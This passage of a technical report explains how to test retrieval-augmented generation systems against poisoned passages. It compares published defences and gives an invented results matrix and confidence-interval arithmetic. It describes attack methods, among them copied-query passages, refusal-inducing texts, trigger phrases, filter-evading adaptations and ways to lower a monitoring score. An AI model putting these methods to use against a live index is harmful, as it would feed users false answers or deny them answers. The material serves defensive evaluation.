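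The choice of measure also affects the comparison. In the table, an attack succeeds if the answer contains the attacker's version and not the correct one. By this measure, GRADA is slightly ahead of GMTP on HotpotQA. When a language model judged the answers instead, GMTP was ahead, with an attack success rate of 2.1% compared with 8.1% for GRADA. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports similar reversals in its comparison of defences. It also reports that defences can introduce the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared, which an average success rate does not show.

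Without an attack, the reranker's effect on answer quality varied by dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, as one might expect from a ranking that puts stability first, and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO. It rose from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions, but that change is smaller than the spread between runs. Under attack on Natural Questions, the language model answered correctly 38.2% of the time with ProGRank and 56.7% with GRADA, which is also five times faster.

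Attacks meant to evade ProGRank had an average answer success of 3.0% on HotpotQA, 1.6% on Natural Questions and 4.9% on MS MARCO. Yin and colleagues don't describe how they built these attacks or report how well they worked without the defence. The low rates could mean that ProGRank is hard to evade, or that passages made stable enough to evade it were no longer similar enough to the query to be retrieved.

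All the attacks in the main comparison used optimized tokens, which ProGRank is designed to detect. Like GMTP, it would probably do poorly against false passages written in plain prose, because hiding a tenth of their words should change their scores about as much as it changes the scores of genuine passages.

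## Running a full test and reading the result

An operator can measure the risk to their own system by running the attacks on a private copy of the index, where injected passages can't reach users. They can't infer that risk from any of these studies, because each one tested only a few kinds of passage on a few collections.

### The threat model and the clean baseline

The operator first decides who could add text to the collection and what that person would know. An employee who can edit a company wiki can read the other documents and guess how colleagues phrase their questions, while a stranger whose web page gets indexed usually knows much less about the documents and the questions. As part of this threat model, the operator also sets k and the number of injected passages per query.

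*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) also lets the attacker use the system as an ordinary user and learn whether a document got through. Any system that shows its sources reveals this.

Next, the operator runs every configuration without injected passages and records ranking quality, the share of queries with a relevant passage in the top k, and the share of correct answers. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the clean system answered 82% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions and 92% on HotpotQA. PoisonedRAG lowered these figures to 27% and 13%. The team had discarded questions for which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer, so the baseline for answer success was zero. An operator who keeps such questions has to subtract the baseline from the answer success measured under attack.

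### The test matrix

The full test runs five types of passage against four configurations, using the same queries throughout. The passages are gradient-optimized text, copies of the full query, copies of part of it, fluent false answers without the query, and passages aimed at both channels of a hybrid retriever. The configurations are BM25, a dense retriever, a hybrid of the two, and the hybrid with a reranker.

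Published test sets cover part of the full test. The PoisonedRAG release contains the attack's target questions and false texts. Liang and colleagues also include texts meant to make the language model refuse to answer. Optimized passages are harder to reuse because those made for a different dense model often fail, which would make the operator's own model falsely appear safe. To generate suitable passages, the operator needs to run the researchers' published code against the model used for the index.

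The PoisonedRAG archive stores only the false texts, and the attack code adds the question when it inserts them. Two testers can therefore both use "the PoisonedRAG passages" but fill in different rows of the matrix, depending on whether they include the question. Kumar and Sahaym found that Contriever's top five results held an average of 4.79 of the five injected passages with the question and 2.40 without it. These match the 96% and 48% that Zou and colleagues reported, so an operator can check their test setup by reproducing both figures before moving to private data.

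### What to record for each query

For each query, the operator records whether any injected passages reached the top k, their best rank, whether a relevant passage remained in the top k, and whether the answer was the attacker's or the correct one. The operator can later use the ranks to calculate the retrieval success rate for a smaller k without repeating the search.

Recording relevant and injected passages together gives four possible outcomes. Sung and colleagues report these outcomes for their hybrid of BM25 and LSA after injecting five copies of the query.

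| Collection | Relevant and injected | Relevant only | Injected only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 54.7% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 0.0% |
| NFCorpus | 54.5% | 0.6% | 36.5% | 8.4% |

On NFCorpus, 9% of queries returned no injected passage, but nearly all of these returned nothing relevant either, so the 9% is weak evidence of resistance. Only 0.6% of all queries returned relevant evidence and no injected text, down from 62.2% before the attack.

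A defence can also remove nearly all the injected passages and still leave the language model without evidence to answer from. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG, a filter that groups the retrieved passages and removes suspiciously similar ones, on PoisonedRAG's passages. The filter removed 99% of the injected passages in Contriever's top five. But for 86 of the 100 questions, all five retrieved passages were injected, and for 84 questions the filter passed no text to the language model.

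### An average that hides a failure

The numbers in this table are invented. They are retrieval success rates for 50 queries per cell.

| Passage type | BM25 | Dense | Hybrid | Hybrid with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-optimized | 0% | 62% | 2% | 0% |
| Full-query copy | 96% | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Partial-query copy | 44% | 18% | 30% | 8% |
| Fluent false answer | 12% | 40% | 24% | 14% |
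| Aimed at both channels | 58% | 46% | 66% | 16% |
| Average | 42% | 52% | 44% | 26% |

The hybrid with a reranker has the lowest average in the last row, at 26%. This understates the risk because the attacker chooses the passage, and copying the question works for 92% of queries. The average also depends on which attacks the tester included. Adding two more gradient-optimized attacks that never succeed would lower it from 26% to 19% without making the system safer.

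The highest rate in each column is a better summary. All four configurations fail on this measure, with highest rates between 92% and 98%. If the threat model excludes attackers who know the whole question, the operator can leave out the row for that attack. The highest rate is then 16% for the reranked hybrid and between 58% and 66% for the other three, so the reranker would be worth having against a weaker attacker.

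### What zero successes in 50 attacks can mean

Each 0% in the table stands for no successes in 50 attacks. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. With a true rate of 2%, the test would still show zero 36% of the time. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which the probability falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/50}=0.071$$

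The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 7%. (The limit of about 6% given earlier for Thornton's hybrid result is one-sided, with the whole 5% error at the upper end.)

The usual textbook interval goes wrong here. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and the estimated standard error is zero when there are no successes, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated data. Even with 100 questions, textbook intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For zero successes in n attacks, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

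$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96$$

which also gives 7.1% for 50 attacks. With 100 attacks it is 3.7%, and getting it below 1% takes about 380.

These limits assume that the attacks are independent. Suppose a test has five scenarios, each repeated with five random seeds, and no attack succeeds. The upper limit is 13% if the 25 runs are independent. If the five runs of a scenario always give the same result, the test contains only five separate observations and the upper limit is 43%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clustered questions also gave unreliable intervals in small tests.

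Repeating a test on the same questions measures how much the results vary from run to run, but not how much they would change with other questions, so it doesn't replace adding questions. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times and left out the variance because it was small. But an answer success rate of 62% on 100 questions has a Wilson interval from 52% to 71%, so 100 questions are too few to distinguish their 62% for black-box PoisonedRAG from their 64% for the white-box version.

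Using the same queries for every configuration does help with comparisons, because the operator can look at the queries on which two configurations differ. In the invented table, the hybrid returned copied questions for 49 queries and the reranked hybrid for 46. Even if the reranker made no query worse, so that the two differed on only three queries, three differences in the same direction would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

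### Why results change with the setup

In a small collection, fewer genuine passages compete with the injected ones. Kumar and Sahaym used MiniLM to search a sample of 24,295 documents from the Natural Questions collection, and 93% of PoisonedRAG's false texts reached the top ten without the copied question. In the full collection, which is 110 times as large, only 48% reached Contriever's top five. The two tests also used different retrievers and values of k, but testing on a small sample will probably inflate the success rate.

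The number of correct passages per question can matter more than the total. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, adding five correct texts per question, or 500 in a collection of 2.7 million, defeated most PoisonedRAG attacks. However, the researchers put the question in front of each correct text, which gave these texts the same advantage as the injected ones. Ordinary articles don't open with the user's question, so adding them may help less.

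Knowing part of a query means something different for short queries than for long ones, as the very short NFCorpus queries showed. The operator should therefore record what share of each query the attacker knows and report results for short and long queries separately.

Chunking can break up an injected document or make it easy to spot. Kumar and Sahaym cut their legal contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so any passage of another length stood out. In another published test they examined, clean passages had 100 words and injected ones mostly had between 119 and 162, so word count alone separated the two almost perfectly. A filter tested on such data may have learned little except length. To avoid this, the operator should add whole documents where new documents normally enter the system and let the system split them.

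The operator should rebuild the index after adding the passages. If BM25 still uses word statistics from the clean collection, it ignores query words missing from that collection, and the test can miss attacks.

The operator also has to decide whether to inject passages for one query at a time or for all of them together. If they are injected together, retrieving a passage written for another query should also count as a success. Counting these passages raised LSA's retrieval success rate on NFCorpus from 80.5% to 96.6% in Sung and colleagues' test.

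### Repeating the test with an attacker who knows the defence

After choosing a defence, the operator runs the matrix again with passages adapted to that defence. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter this way on Natural Questions. It missed 3.0% of the original injected passages, but 97.7% after an attacker adapted them using only the filter's accept-or-reject decisions.

A simpler check is to change one feature of the passages while keeping the false claim. Kumar and Sahaym tested RAGuard, a filter that examines a passage's perplexity and its similarity to the query. (This is not the system in the RAGuard study of rewritten documents.) The filter missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's passages when they included the copied question and 76.3% when they didn't, and it wrongly removed about 6% of clean passages in both cases. Much of its success had come from detecting the copied question. Kumar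 and Sahaym used their own version of the filter and only 40 questions, but the difference is large.

One survey of 21 published evaluations of defences found that at least eight used passages containing the question, and 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold used. Without that rate, a filter that removes nearly every passage looks like a perfect defence.

Many detection studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random injected passage gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A filter can have a high AUROC and still fail at its chosen threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym padded medical passages to the usual length, their filter still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the injected passages. A threshold that removed 5% of clean passages would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. The operator should therefore record both error rates at the threshold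 they plan to use.

Adapted passages also have to remain retrievable. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical passages and also removed the question from them, the filter missed every one that was retrieved. But the retriever returned only 18% of them, so the filter's miss rate alone greatly overstates how often the attack reached the language model.

### RAG Security Bench

RAG Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, is a broad comparison covering 13 attacks. Seven are meant to produce a false answer, three to make the system refuse a particular question, and three to make it refuse any question containing a trigger phrase. The team tested seven defences on five datasets and two expanded versions of each, with 100 target questions per category of attack. The table gives answer success rates for three of the attacks on Natural Questions. For the refusal attack, success means the system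 says it doesn't know.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Copied question with an instruction | Text that prompts a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 87% |
| Rephrasing the query | 62% | 93% | 97% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 88% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 94% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 1% |

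InstructRAG asks the language model to explain how the passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG has it combine the passages with what it already knows. Both stopped the refusal attack but did little against PoisonedRAG, and averaging the results across attacks would hide that difference. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

TrustRAG had the lowest rates, but it reduced accuracy. Under PoisonedRAG, the system with TrustRAG answered 68% of questions correctly on Natural Questions and 60% on HotpotQA, compared with 82% and 92% for the undefended system without an attack. Zhang and colleagues found in the logs that the filter often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were harmless. TrustRAG then prompts the language model to answer from its training alone. That works for many encyclopedia questions, but training data contains little about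 a company's private documents, so accuracy could fall much further there.

Some results depend on a single setting. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded on Natural Questions with cosine scoring but succeeded 97% of the time with the inner product. When queries were rephrased as a defence under cosine scoring, the system refused 30% of the questions. The attack had no effect without the defence, so the rephrasing itself may have caused many of these refusals. Running each defence on the clean collection would show whether it did.

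PoisonedRAG's answer success also depends on which model writes the false texts. It rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, although slightly fewer of the passages were retrieved.

RAG Security Bench is little help in choosing between lexical and dense retrieval, because its retriever comparison covers only three trained models. Zhang and colleagues mention hybrid retrieval only as a possible defence. Their term "hybrid defense" refers instead to TrustRAG's combination of a filter and a prompt.

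### Monitoring after deployment

A test covers only the attacks that the operator thought of, so it makes sense to keep watching the live system. Thornton proposes a measure called query pattern differential (QPD). The operator marks some queries as sensitive, such as questions about bypassing authentication, and others as harmless. The score of a document d is the share of its retrievals that come from sensitive queries:

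$$\text{QPD}(d)=\frac{\text{freq}_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{\text{freq}_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+\text{freq}_{\text{harmless}}(d)}$$

A document retrieved for 18 sensitive queries and two harmless ones scores 0.9. A high score is suspicious because an attacker who wants to stay hidden writes documents that appear only for the target queries.

Thornton measured detection by F1, which combines the share of injected documents caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The best F1 was 0.632 on FEVER and 0.171 on Security Stack Exchange. A detector that catches every injected document would score about 0.63 if just over half of its alerts were wrong. One that catches half of them would score about 0.17 if one in ten of its alerts were correct.

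QPD probably does worse on Security Stack Exchange because a genuine answer about authentication bypass is also retrieved mostly for sensitive queries. Even so, it had the highest F1 of the four methods tested on both collections. A search for unusual keywords scored 0.400 on FEVER but only 0.010 on Security Stack Exchange, where words like "injection" are normal.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, QPD caught 66.7% of injected documents on FEVER and 16.7% on Security Stack Exchange. Thornton estimates 9.7 and 6.8 alerts a day, and calls this manageable for human reviewers. These numbers are exactly 0.01% of the documents in each collection, so Thornton seems to assume that the system checks every document once a day. At the same rate, a collection of 2.7 million passages would produce about 270 false alerts a day.

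The score is also unstable for documents that are rarely retrieved. A document returned only once, for a sensitive query, scores 1. Because the score uses raw counts, it depends on the mix of queries too. If the system receives 50 sensitive queries and 1,000 harmless ones, a document returned for every sensitive query and 5% of the harmless ones scores only 0.5. Comparing retrieval rates instead of counts would give 0.95.

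An attacker can lower a document's score by letting it appear more often for harmless queries. Thornton's documents aimed at both channels appeared for 39% to 54% of harmless queries on average. If such a document also appears for every sensitive query, its score calculated from rates is between 0.65 and 0.72, so a threshold near 1 would miss it. A false answer to an everyday question such as "who wrote Hamlet" would go undetected unless the operator had marked that question as sensitive.

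QPD needs retrievals before it can flag anything, so users may receive an injected document before the first alert. The operator can shorten this delay by running a fixed set of sensitive and harmless queries whenever new documents enter the index.
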